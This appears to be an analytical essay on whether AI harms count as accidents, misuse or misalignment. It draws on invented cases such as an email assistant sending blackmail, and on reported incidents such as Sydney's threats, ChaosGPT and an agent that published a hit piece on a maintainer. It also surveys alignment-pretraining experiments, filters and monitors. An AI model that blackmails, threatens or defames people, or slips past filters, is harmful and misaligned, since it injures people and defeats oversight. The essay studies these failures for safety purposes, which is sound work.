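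The two intentions combine in four ways, shown here with invented cases:

| | Wanted no harm | Wanted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want a dangerous agent | Researcher | Petty fraudster |
| Wanted a dangerous agent | Novelist or safety tester | Attacker |

The researcher asks a model for an excellent proof that a bank's new payment program is secure. Hardly any human could write one, so the model predicts what a malign AI would write. A proof checker accepts every step, but the theorem covers slightly less than the researcher needed, and thieves find a way into the program through the gap.

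A novelist wants convincing threats for a thriller, so she asks her assistant, which has access to her email, to play a blackmailer. She has named the victim after a neighbour. The assistant emails a blackmail letter to the real neighbour, who pays. The novelist wanted the blackmail to happen only in the story. A safety tester would be in the same position if he asked for a saboteur in a test network he thought was sealed, but a colleague had forgotten to seal it.

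The petty fraudster, hoping to make a few hundred dollars, asks for a program that collects card numbers through a fake shop and evades all security software. A human is about as unlikely to write a program that good as to write the researcher's proof, so the model again predicts the output of a malign AI. The program steals the card numbers, then spreads to a hospital and shuts down its computers.

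An attacker gives a model stolen passwords for a city's water pumps and tells it to act as a saboteur. The model turns the pumps off, as he hoped.

These cases show that deliberate prompting and misuse don't always go together. The novelist prompted for a dangerous agent on purpose but meant no harm. The fraudster meant harm, but he got his dangerous agent through an ordinary context, since he only wanted a good program. The two harms in his case also need separate labels, because he wanted the stolen card numbers but not the dead computers in the hospital.

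### Five definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident by what the designer intended. A human designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper offers no matching definition of misuse. Its main example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The person who designs such a robot also decides what it is for, so there is only one intention to consider.

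If the developer of a language model counts as the designer, all four cases could be accidents, even the attack on the pumps, because the developer doesn't know what users will ask for and had none of this in mind. (Amodei and colleagues connect accidents with poor design, so the attack might not count if no better design could have prevented it.) The user could instead count as the designer, because the prompt sets the task. Then the novelist's letter and the hospital are accidents, but the stolen card numbers and the pumps are not.

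*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) defines misuse as people using AI unethically, and malicious motives are only the clearest case. It defines an accident as harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, but doesn't specify whose intentions the behaviour has to depart from. One event can be both, because the first definition concerns the user's ethics and the second concerns the system's behaviour. The fraudster used AI unethically, and his program also did something he never intended. The novelist's letter is an accident, but it might also be misuse if it was unethical to give a blackmailer a real neighbour's name and a working email account.

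A more elaborate scheme comes from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk:

- In misuse, the user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- In a mistake, the AI does not know that its output will have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend, and the user did not want them either.
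- Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The label depends heavily on what the AI "knows", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly. An AI knows the reason an output is harmful if that reason is present in the system or its training, so that it could in principle predict the reason, even if it can't put it into words. By contrast, a model that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

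Under this definition, a faithful simulation can be misalignment even if the model has no goals. A predictor writes what a malign AI would write because of its training data and its internal estimate of who the author is. Shah and colleagues list both unsuitable training inputs and flawed cognition among the reasons that make an output misaligned. The researcher's treacherous proof would therefore count as misalignment, although the predictor made no prediction error.

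The novelist's letter could be misalignment if the model had information suggesting that the address belonged to a real person, such as an earlier message mentioning her neighbour, and a mistake if it didn't. The fraudster's case combines misuse with misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect such combinations, and write that their areas overlap and that a mixed case will usually need safeguards from each.

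In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk, Krueger (2023) objected mainly to the idea that every catastrophe must be either an accident or misuse. Two commenters defended the distinction with simple definitions. Steven Byrnes's definition depended on whether "the people who turned on" an AI that kills everyone wanted it to do so, and Rob Bensinger's depended on whether the developers intended the bad outcome.

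Bensinger and Byrnes both seem to have imagined a team that builds an AI and then runs it. A chart that Byrnes posted in the discussion was explicitly about a single team creating a single AI. But with a commercial model, one company does the training and someone outside it uses the model. Taken literally, Bensinger's definition would make the attack on the pumps an accident, because the company never wanted it. He is very unlikely to have meant that. Byrnes's wording works better if "turning on" the AI includes starting a session with it.

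Bensinger added a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to use an AI to become a dictator and loses control of it, the result counts as an accident, because his plans don't matter if he can't carry them out. This rule fits the hospital case well, but it fits the fraudster's case less well because he did carry out part of his plan.

| Definition | Novelist's letter | Stolen card numbers | Hospital |
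|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, with the developer as designer | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| Amodei and colleagues, with the user as designer | Accident | Not an accident | Accident |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Misuse | Accident and misuse |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake or misalignment | Misuse | Misalignment and misuse |
| Byrnes, with the user as the one who turns it on | Accident | Misuse | Accident |
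| Bensinger, taken literally | Accident | Accident | Accident |

A label is much clearer if it names the person whose intention it reflects. The theft of the card numbers was misuse by the fraudster, and the developer neither wanted it nor took part in it. The harm to the hospital was an accident even from the fraudster's point of view, though he is not innocent.

The hospital case also shows that an AI can cause harm either by doing what its user wants or by failing to. A model that followed the fraudster's wishes more closely would not have harmed the hospital, but it would still have stolen the card numbers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that both kinds of risk are severe and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

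*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls unintended harm "accidental" even when nothing malfunctions, since a system can perform its task well and still produce results its designers wanted to avoid. This definition fits faithful simulation, where the model predicts correctly and the harm comes from what it predicts. But in the paper's examples, developers and users both mean well, so it gives little guidance on the fraudster.

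### Carelessness

None of these definitions has much to do with how careful people were. The novelist could have changed her neighbour's name or disconnected her email. If she had taken every precaution and a software fault had sent the letter anyway, the label would be the same under most of the definitions.

Porby calls some careless cases "accidental misuse". The term came up in a discussion of goal-agnostic systems, which have no fixed preferences about the outside world. A commenter had described a danger that involves neither a malicious person nor an AI with bad goals. A very capable system of this kind might do something vast and irreversible, such as releasing machines that copy themselves without limit, because it is much better at inventing things than at checking the consequences. It could check more thoroughly, but it has no wish of its own to. The commenter thought that even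 the system might afterwards judge the result to be bad.

porby agreed that this could happen but attributed it to the people in charge. They would have failed to turn the system into an agent that makes sure before it does anything drastic, and that preferably talks to them first. On the usual definition, misuse requires someone who intended harm, so "accidental misuse" is a contradiction. porby evidently means any bad use, whatever the user wanted.

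This difference can distort comparisons of risk estimates. In the same discussion, porby put the probability of doom from AI at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse, so the probability of doom from misuse is roughly 23%. Someone who counts only intended harm as misuse might give a far lower figure and still agree with porby about what is likely to happen.

Hubinger and colleagues give a more ordinary example of carelessness. A member of the team that built a powerful predictor might ask it about their own great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or look up share prices for the year they plan to retire. Questions about the distant future make it more likely that the model will predict text written by a malign AI, so the answers could be manipulative. They discuss this under less careful actors and treat misuse by governments and terrorists separately.

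The curious team member intends no more harm than the researcher who asked for a proof, but someone on that team ought to know why the question is dangerous. A definition based only on intention can't distinguish the team member from an outsider who asks the same question unaware of the risk.

### When the side effect is known

Krueger's objection starts from this kind of case. He expects most existential risk from AI to be "structural", like climate change, where many people each contribute a little for understandable reasons. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he writes, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. In Krueger's view, calling the result misuse suggests a supervillain, while calling it an accident suggests that nobody could have seen it coming and excuses people who should have known better. When Byrnes proposed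 using "accident" for any catastrophe that the people in charge didn't want, Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

The 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian is a good test of this claim. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although early commentators blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. They didn't want anyone to die, but they had removed a safeguard against this kind of crash, so it is hard to call the risk unknown.

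Several people replied that an accident can be somebody's fault. John Wentworth said he associates the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Byrnes mentioned that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. He also gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into an IKEA.

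These examples show that people can be blamed for accidents, but the word "accident" may still affect how much blame they get. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, compared using the word to a child's excuse after breaking a vase, and said that road safety experts are giving it up for this reason. Byrnes agreed that the child is asking for less blame than if he had done it on purpose. But the parents would probably answer that he should have been more careful, blaming him while accepting that it was an accident.

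Part of the dispute is therefore about a word's connotations, which differ between people and professions, and the rest is about what it means to intend something. Krueger asked Bensinger whether by "intended" he meant that the developers sought the outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. The Uber crash was an accident under the narrower meaning and close to intended under the broader one, although calling it misuse would still be odd.

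Seb Farquhar, who also later co-authored the Google DeepMind paper, suggested that negligent but unintended events belong between accident and misuse. Someone proposed calling them "gross negligence" or "recklessness", but Bensinger objected that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was meant for others. Bensinger also worried that "accident" sounds minor, since people also use it for a broken plate.

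Byrnes came to agree that accident and misuse are not a good pair of categories for existential risk, partly because some catastrophes fit neither. For example, two countries at war might each tell an AI to win, and the two AIs might together kill everyone. Each AI would have done roughly what its generals asked, possibly without malice on either side. Krueger replied that the generals surely didn't intend human extinction, and that intentions are perhaps best understood as incomplete specifications. The novelist's intention was also incomplete. She intended a frightening letter but had no intention about who would receive it, because she didn't imagine it would be sent.

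Farquhar's middle category seems worth having, and it doesn't require a new word. It is enough to state, for each person involved, whether they wanted the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. The novelist didn't want the neighbour to suffer, but she could have foreseen trouble if she knew that the assistant could send email without asking. The fraudster wanted a theft and probably couldn't have foreseen the hospital. (How the law treats harm that someone should have foreseen is a separate matter.)

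### The first case and the hundredth

What people can foresee changes with experience. Suppose a widely used assistant unexpectedly simulates a blackmailer while handling a user's email, and the same thing later happens to 99 other users. A definition based on the user's intention gives all hundred cases the same label, because none of the users intended harm. But Amodei and colleagues require an accident to be unexpected, and the developer can hardly call the later cases unexpected.

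Even the first time, the developer may have no good reason to be surprised. At the invented rate, which gave about 100 cases in a billion conversations, the probability of no cases is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, if the conversations are independent. A developer who knew the rate and released the model anyway would have been practically certain that somebody would meet a dangerous agent, without knowing who.

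Usually the developer doesn't know the rate. Suppose that k cases occur in the first N conversations, where N is large, and that the developer initially considered every possible rate equally likely. The probability of at least one more case in the next N conversations is then

1 − (1/2)^(k + 1)

| Cases so far | Probability of another in an equal number of conversations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% |
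| 2 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 98.4% |

The starting assumption is pessimistic, since it gives even odds of a first case after a clean record. A developer with good safety tests could justify a lower figure. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes the model in the meantime. Still, a developer who does nothing can't plausibly claim to be surprised by the sixth case.

Dagon, a commenter on Krueger's post, similarly argued that people usually say "accident" for a single unexpected outcome, not for a risk that somebody takes repeatedly. Erich Grunewald objected that planes crash regularly and people always call it an accident, even though the engineers know that some crashes will happen and take the risk very seriously. His example suggests that repetition alone doesn't decide the label. What people do between cases also matters. An airline that investigates a crash and repairs the fault in its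 other planes has a better claim to call the next crash an accident than one that changes nothing.

How foreseeable a case is also depends on how broadly one describes it. No developer can claim to be surprised that "the model simulated a dangerous agent", because researchers have been writing about this possibility for years, but almost any developer can claim to be surprised that "the model hid a weakness in a payment program by proving a slightly different theorem". A sensible description would be specific enough to suggest a precaution, such as having the assistant ask before it sends a letter.

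### Sydney and ChaosGPT

Two incidents from 2023 show that the labels are hard to apply. That February, Microsoft added a chatbot with the internal code name Sydney to its Bing search engine. In a long conversation, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also threatened a student who had published its confidential instructions.

Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the dark side of a personality, so he was in much the same position as a safety tester. He hadn't asked for a declaration of love, and neither he nor Microsoft wanted anyone to come to harm. Under most of the definitions, the episode would therefore be an accident, although Shah and colleagues would probably call it misalignment, since the behaviour came from the model and its training. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns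 because long ones were more likely to go wrong. If Microsoft had left their length unlimited, Krueger could fairly have called any further threats a known side effect.

In April 2023, an anonymous person created ChaosGPT by giving Auto-GPT goals that included destroying humanity. Auto-GPT is an open-source program that has a language model work towards a goal in steps. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons and posted menacing messages on Twitter, but it did no known damage.

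The words of a prompt are weak evidence of what its writer wants, even when they state a goal plainly. These instructions openly asked for both a dangerous agent and harm, as the attacker might, but their writer also published a video of the attempt and may have wanted only an audience. In that case, the writer is more like the novelist. Nobody was hurt, so a definition that starts from harm does not apply here.

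### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In a case from February 2026, much more is known about what the person behind the agent wrote. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He rejected a small code improvement submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. According to Willison (2026), a programmer's blog entry from 12 February, the agent responded with a link to a post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

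In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of articles on his blog, Shambaugh considers whether a person ordered the agent's attack on him. He found that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the hit piece 8 hours into that stretch, which suggests that no human was typing.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* says the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own through a computer. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says the agent's main task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported someone's comment,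 the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this line stands between two denials and contradicts the rest, so "did" is probably a slip for "did not".

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, to support free speech and not to back down when it is right. It also tells the agent not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contains no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

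Whoever wrote this file wanted a proud, stubborn programmer and wrote a context in which a predictor should produce one. When somebody rejects such a programmer's work, an indignant blog post is a fairly likely continuation. Faithful simulation is therefore a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it by running the same models with a milder file. It is unclear how much of the file the operator wrote. OpenClaw invites an agent to edit its own personality file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about not backing down was added. Some parts have human-looking spelling mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI writing.

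Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human pretended to be an AI. So in his view there is about a 25% chance that somebody intended the attack, which would make it misuse by almost any definition.

In the more likely case, the operator wanted neither the attack nor an agent that would make one. Byrnes would call this an accident, because the person who turned the agent on didn't want the result. It also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of an accident, and might be misuse as well if it is unethical to let such an agent interact with strangers with hardly any supervision. Shah and colleagues' definitions are harder to apply because they depend on the developer's intent, and there were several developers. The operator had switched between models from different companies,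 and somebody else had written OpenClaw. Presumably none of these developers wanted the attack, which would make it misalignment if the model had enough information to recognise the harm. It seems to have had enough, since the post was written to damage a named person's reputation.

Shambaugh's view is close to Farquhar's middle category. If the operator wrote the combative lines, Shambaugh considers the attack a predictable but unintended result of "negligence / apathy". This seems fair if "predictable" means that some quarrel was likely. It is less obvious that anyone would have predicted that the agent would research a stranger's background and publish a long denunciation, particularly as Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like it.

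The operator's conduct after publication is easier to judge. The operator learned of the angry reaction and told the agent only to "act more professional". The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Even if the attack began as an accident, the operator knew during that time that a damaging post was online and the agent was still running. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

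The agent's account also posted a comment about responsibility, arguing that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt, whereas an employer can discipline or dismiss an employee. But the operator could have switched the agent off at any time, and the account stopped posting after Shambaugh asked for that.

The affair led to a second incident that supports Shah and Byrnes on blame. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Nobody seems to have intended this, yet the reporter apologised and accepted responsibility, so readers knew whom to hold to account. In the original case, nobody could hold the operator to account because the operator was anonymous.

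Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a malicious person directs such agents or a careless one fails to supervise them, because the damage to the target is the same. But the operator's share of the blame depends considerably on which it was, and on when it happened. OpenClaw had been available for only about two weeks when Shambaugh described the attack, so the operator could honestly not have foreseen it. Anyone who now gives an agent a similar personality and the same freedom has a widely reported example of what it might do.

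## What changes when the harm is treated as an alignment problem or as misuse

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant that can read and send her email to get her deposit back from her former landlord. Her inbox contains months of angry messages, and in one of them a neighbour mentions that the landlord hides his rental income from the tax office. The assistant writes to the landlord that the tax office will hear about the hidden income unless he pays by Friday, and he pays. The tenant never thought of blackmail. A second user gets the same letter by telling the assistant to act as a blackmailer.

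The company that runs the assistant would probably treat the tenant's letter as an alignment problem and the second user's letter as misuse. Different people would then deal with each letter, and they would judge their success differently:

| | Alignment problem | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Researchers who train the model | Staff who control access, perhaps the police |
| What they change | Training data, training methods, instructions to the model | Accounts, filters, rules for users |
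| Sign of success | Fewer threats from inboxes like the tenant's | Fewer malicious requests that succeed |

The researchers could write many inboxes that each contain a quarrel and a secret, give the model an innocent request for each one, and count the threats it writes. If one inbox in 1,000 used to produce a threat, they would need about 3,000 runs without a threat to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. The staff who deal with misuse could hire people to try to obtain threatening letters. They could also count the requests they block, but a fall in that number may mean either that attackers have given up or that they have learned to avoid detection.

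Each group can succeed by its own measure without preventing the other letter. Banning the second user doesn't change how the model reads the tenant's inbox, and a model that has learned to stay calm in quarrels may still play a blackmailer on request.

### Changing what the model predicts

Hubinger and colleagues classify the accidental simulation of a malign AI as a failure of outer alignment, and most of their remedies are meant to make the model more likely to simulate a human author.

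A user can describe a world with fewer powerful AIs, for example one where computing has become very expensive or investors have lost interest in AI, but this can't reduce the risk below the floor set by AIs that may already exist. The predictor may also assign the described events different probabilities than the user does. If it models international politics well enough to give nuclear war an extremely low probability, a user who thinks war is fairly likely could describe an event with a probability below that floor without noticing. For predictions about the future, users could first get the predictor's probability for each event, but Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for an imaginary version of the present.

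Another remedy is to predict the past. A model trained only on old text should give a very low probability to a superintelligence already existing, because one was improbable at the time. But the developer loses the newer data, and users can't ask about anything recent. The developer could instead train on everything and have users ask about an alternative past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But data up to 2022 shows that no such war happened, so the model might treat the request as fiction, or as evidence that a deceptive AI has falsified the record.

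Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model learns to predict a world that contains AIs but never to predict text written by one. Hubinger and colleagues see three problems with this. First, the filter has to be almost perfect, because any AI text that gets through teaches the model that AIs write some of the text it predicts. If a quarter of web pages contain AI text and the filter misses 1% of those pages, about one in 300 of the remaining pages contains AI text. Second, developers don't know how to control what a model infers from the way they collected its data. Third, a malign superintelligence could persuade humans to write what it wants, and their text would pass even a perfect filter.

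The simplest remedy is to ask the model for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a series of increasingly improbable requests, measuring the quality of the results, and stopping when it no longer improves. Going further makes the model more likely to simulate an AI author without producing better work. The advice is sensible at any level of ability, but it limits users to what some group of humans could conceivably have done, so anyone who wants more needs another method.

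These remedies do little for the tenant. Blackmailers can be human, so a world without AIs still contains plenty of them. She could have asked for less, in the everyday sense, by requesting a draft of a polite letter instead of telling the assistant to get the money back.

### Changing how the data portray AI

Hubinger and colleagues also considered describing a world where AIs are more likely to be aligned, for instance because every major laboratory uses a safer method. They thought this would require a very good idea of how to align powerful AIs, which nobody had. A developer can try something similar by adding training data in which AIs behave well.

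In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Only the material about AI differed between models. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, about 9% of the main training data. For two others, they kept the ordinary data and added invented news articles, research papers, stories and other texts in which an AI faced a serious decision. These additions made up about 1% of the total. The AI made the aligned choice in one set of texts and the misaligned choice in the other.

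The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues kept the other 1,503 out of the process to see whether the effect would carry over. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

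| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. In the formula over sources, the good examples change what sort of AI the model predicts when the context identifies the speaker as an AI. Many of them also describe the AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas filtered data contains hardly any examples of an AI making such a decision. The low rate on the other questions shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular situations, although those questions had the same format and covered similar dangers.

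The advantage persisted after assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Even the model trained on misaligned examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train that behaviour away later. So developers can't assume that every story about a treacherous AI makes the final assistant worse.

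Without that instruction, assistant training made the best model slightly worse, with 13% misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the safety data. Their documents were about deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in the assistant training mostly taught the model to refuse toxic or dangerous requests. If they are right, how the harm was classified mattered in practice, because examples collected to prevent misuse did little for alignment and may have weakened it.

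Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training captured most of the benefit, and the models lost an average of only 2–4 percentage points across seven tests of ability. But the models only had to choose between two answers, which is much easier than behaving well for hours with access to someone's email. They were also small and had no reinforcement learning on graded tasks, which frontier developers now use heavily. The added documents did not stop the models from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on narrowly harmful examples.

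That last problem is difficult partly because harmful training data can look harmless. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 chat examples that had all passed content moderation. The researchers compared four approaches on four models. Cleaning the data with a system that forecasts which examples will cause misalignment added the least misalignment in every model, with a tie in one. Deleting half the examples at random was the worst approach in three of the models, so the benefit didn't come from having less data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes work on the initial training text, in which some researchers mark harmful passages with a special token and others insert safety judgments between passages so that the model learns to monitor what it reads.

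Better portrayals of AI might well have helped the tenant, whose assistant was supposed to be an AI acting for her. They would probably help less against the second user, who asked for a blackmailer, because stories about honest machines do little to change how a model predicts a blackmailer will behave.

### Controlling who uses the model

The usual remedies for misuse try to keep malicious people from using the model's predictions, without changing the predictions themselves. A company can restrict access by keeping the model on its own servers, checking who its customers are, and reserving dangerous abilities for people it has vetted. It can run an input filter, usually a second model that reads each prompt and blocks those that seem intended to cause harm. It can publish a usage policy that forbids blackmail and close the accounts of people who break it. It can also protect the model's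 weights, the numbers adjusted in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the other safeguards.

None of these safeguards would stop the tenant, because they are designed to catch people with bad intentions and her case involves no such person. She is a genuine customer with a reasonable request, and she has broken no rule that she knows of. Her prompt contains no sign of a wish to blackmail anyone, and nobody has stolen the weights.

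A filter for malicious conversations would do little to stop dangerous agents that arise in ordinary contexts, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 10,000 of a billion conversations are malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It stops 9,500 malicious conversations and about a million innocent ones. At the rate of 1 in 10 million used earlier, ordinary contexts also produce about 100 dangerous agents. If those contexts look no more suspicious than other innocent ones, the filter has a 0.1% chance of blocking each one and about a 90% chance of blocking none of them.

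A malicious user can exploit the same weakness by making a request look innocent. The criminal and the worried customer who paste in the same two messages from a fraudster are an extreme example. Their prompts are identical, so a filter that sees only the prompt has to block both or neither. Checking customers' identities might separate the two, but only if the criminal already has a record.

Some safeguards work whether or not the user is malicious. A separate program could read every outgoing letter and stop those that contain threats. Keeping the model's activity within the assistant's normal range, as Lu and colleagues did, may also help in both cases, since it made replies safer after both emotional conversations and deliberate prompts. Requiring the user to approve each letter would mainly help with accidents, because the tenant would presumably refuse to send a threat, but the second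 user would approve it at once.

Some remedies for misuse also belong in training. Tice and colleagues point to earlier work in which strict filtering of the initial training data kept models from learning chosen technical subjects. A terrorist who gets past every filter on such a model's use still can't obtain a weapon design from it if it lacks the information needed to produce one. This remedy falls to the same people who would handle an alignment problem, even though it is meant to stop a malicious user.

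### Does a safe predictor only move the risk?

Porby attributes 75–80% of an estimated 30% probability of doom from AI to misuse, which leaves only 6–7.5% for everything else. But porby counts careless use as misuse, while Hubinger and colleagues count the accidental simulation of a malign AI as an alignment failure. Porby doesn't say how much of the misuse would be accidental. The table shows what happens to the estimate for various invented shares, using the middle of porby's range:

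| Share of porby's misuse that nobody intended | Doom from intended misuse | Doom from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 7% |
| A quarter | 17% | 13% |
| Half | 12% | 18% |
| Three quarters | 6% | 24% |

The total is 30% in every row, but alignment looks like a minor problem in the first row and the main problem in the last.

This gives some support to the charge that calling a predictor safe merely reclassifies the risk. A developer might say that the model has no goals and would never blackmail anyone on its own, so any blackmail is the users' fault. That could all be true and still make no difference to the landlord.

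Porby's *FAQ* says that people should treat the abilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons, but it claims that such a system gives people more opportunities to notice and correct their mistakes. Several independent monitors have a reasonable chance of catching a predictor's bad outputs if the predictor isn't trying to outwit them. A predictor also has no motive to disguise its internal workings, so researchers can study them more easily. A powerful optimiser with a bad goal would have reasons to defeat both safeguards.

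One commenter doubted that companies would use these opportunities. He imagined a trading firm whose AI secretly breaks insider trading rules. If the firm is never caught, other investors bear the cost and the firm has little reason to change. It might also be too confident and make an irreversible mistake before it had learned caution from smaller ones. Porby replied that such behaviour isn't necessarily easy to reach by accident, and that severe failures should be rarer than minor ones. Visible failures and the threat of liability should then frighten careless companies into making some effort, though porby conceded that this guarantees nothing.

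Another commenter thought it nearly impossible to keep such systems away from malicious or incompetent people forever. In their view, preventing misuse might require a powerful AI that relentlessly pursues that goal, which would bring back the original alignment problem. Porby agreed that something strong would be necessary but expected that a system people can still correct would be strong enough.

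The charge is right if replacing a goal-directed AI with a predictor leaves the total risk unchanged. But if, for example, the same companies would have had a 50% chance of causing doom by building optimisers, Porby's estimate of 30% would mean that the predictor cut the risk by two fifths. The charge would then be wrong, even though most of the remaining risk was misuse. Porby gives no such figure for comparison, so the 30% estimate can't show whether the charge is right. The arguments about monitoring and correction give some reason to expect a real reduction, but these arguments are much weaker where a malicious person controls the model, since that person can switch the monitors off.

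### A proof about an honest predictor

A language model learns from a villain's speech by learning to continue it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor, called Scientist AI, that would learn from the speech without being trained to imitate the villain. Scientist AI takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true.

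Before training, software would turn every source into one of two kinds of record. Measurements, computed results and proved theorems would become statements of fact. Almost everything else would become a communication act, which records who said something and when. One of the paper's examples is a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This record is true even though the claim is false. The predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, because its truth could explain why someone made it.

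The predictor treats expressions of desire the same way. If a machine in a novel says that it must avoid being switched off, the predictor takes as data that a character said so and infers why. Its training never rewards it for speaking as the machine would. Similarly, given the invented adviser's guarantee of profits, it could assign a probability of 0.84 to his being a fraudster. Someone could still ask whether he will request the bank password next, and the predictor should give a probability of about 0.34. It would then be faithfully predicting a dangerous agent, but its output would be a probability rather than a message to the victim.

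Training would use a fixed set of data and never reward the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. It is meant to prevent the predictor from learning to steer the world, for example by making self-fulfilling forecasts. The design also doesn't start from an existing language model, which might already have learned to imitate human drives. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software has to achieve but give no finished algorithm for it.

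Their main theorem concerns the chance that training will nevertheless produce a dangerous predictor. The system includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the odds of that harm by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

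P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If we group all the predictors that training could start from by how well they fit the data, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, so the theorem would be useless.

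The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the average over all groups can't be larger. It is harder to show that C and R are both small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They say that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together, and that consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring such combinations. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none wouldn't confirm it.

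The chance of severe harm depends heavily on whether a predictor's mistakes are independent. In the paper's example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to misjudge 100 important replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a single false belief about psychology might cause all of them, and the share would then be one in 100. Bengio and colleagues offer the smaller number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

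The theorem also measures danger by the best estimate that the data support, so even a perfectly honest predictor will miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The guarantee doesn't cover separate, uncoordinated mistakes, or harm from people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor.

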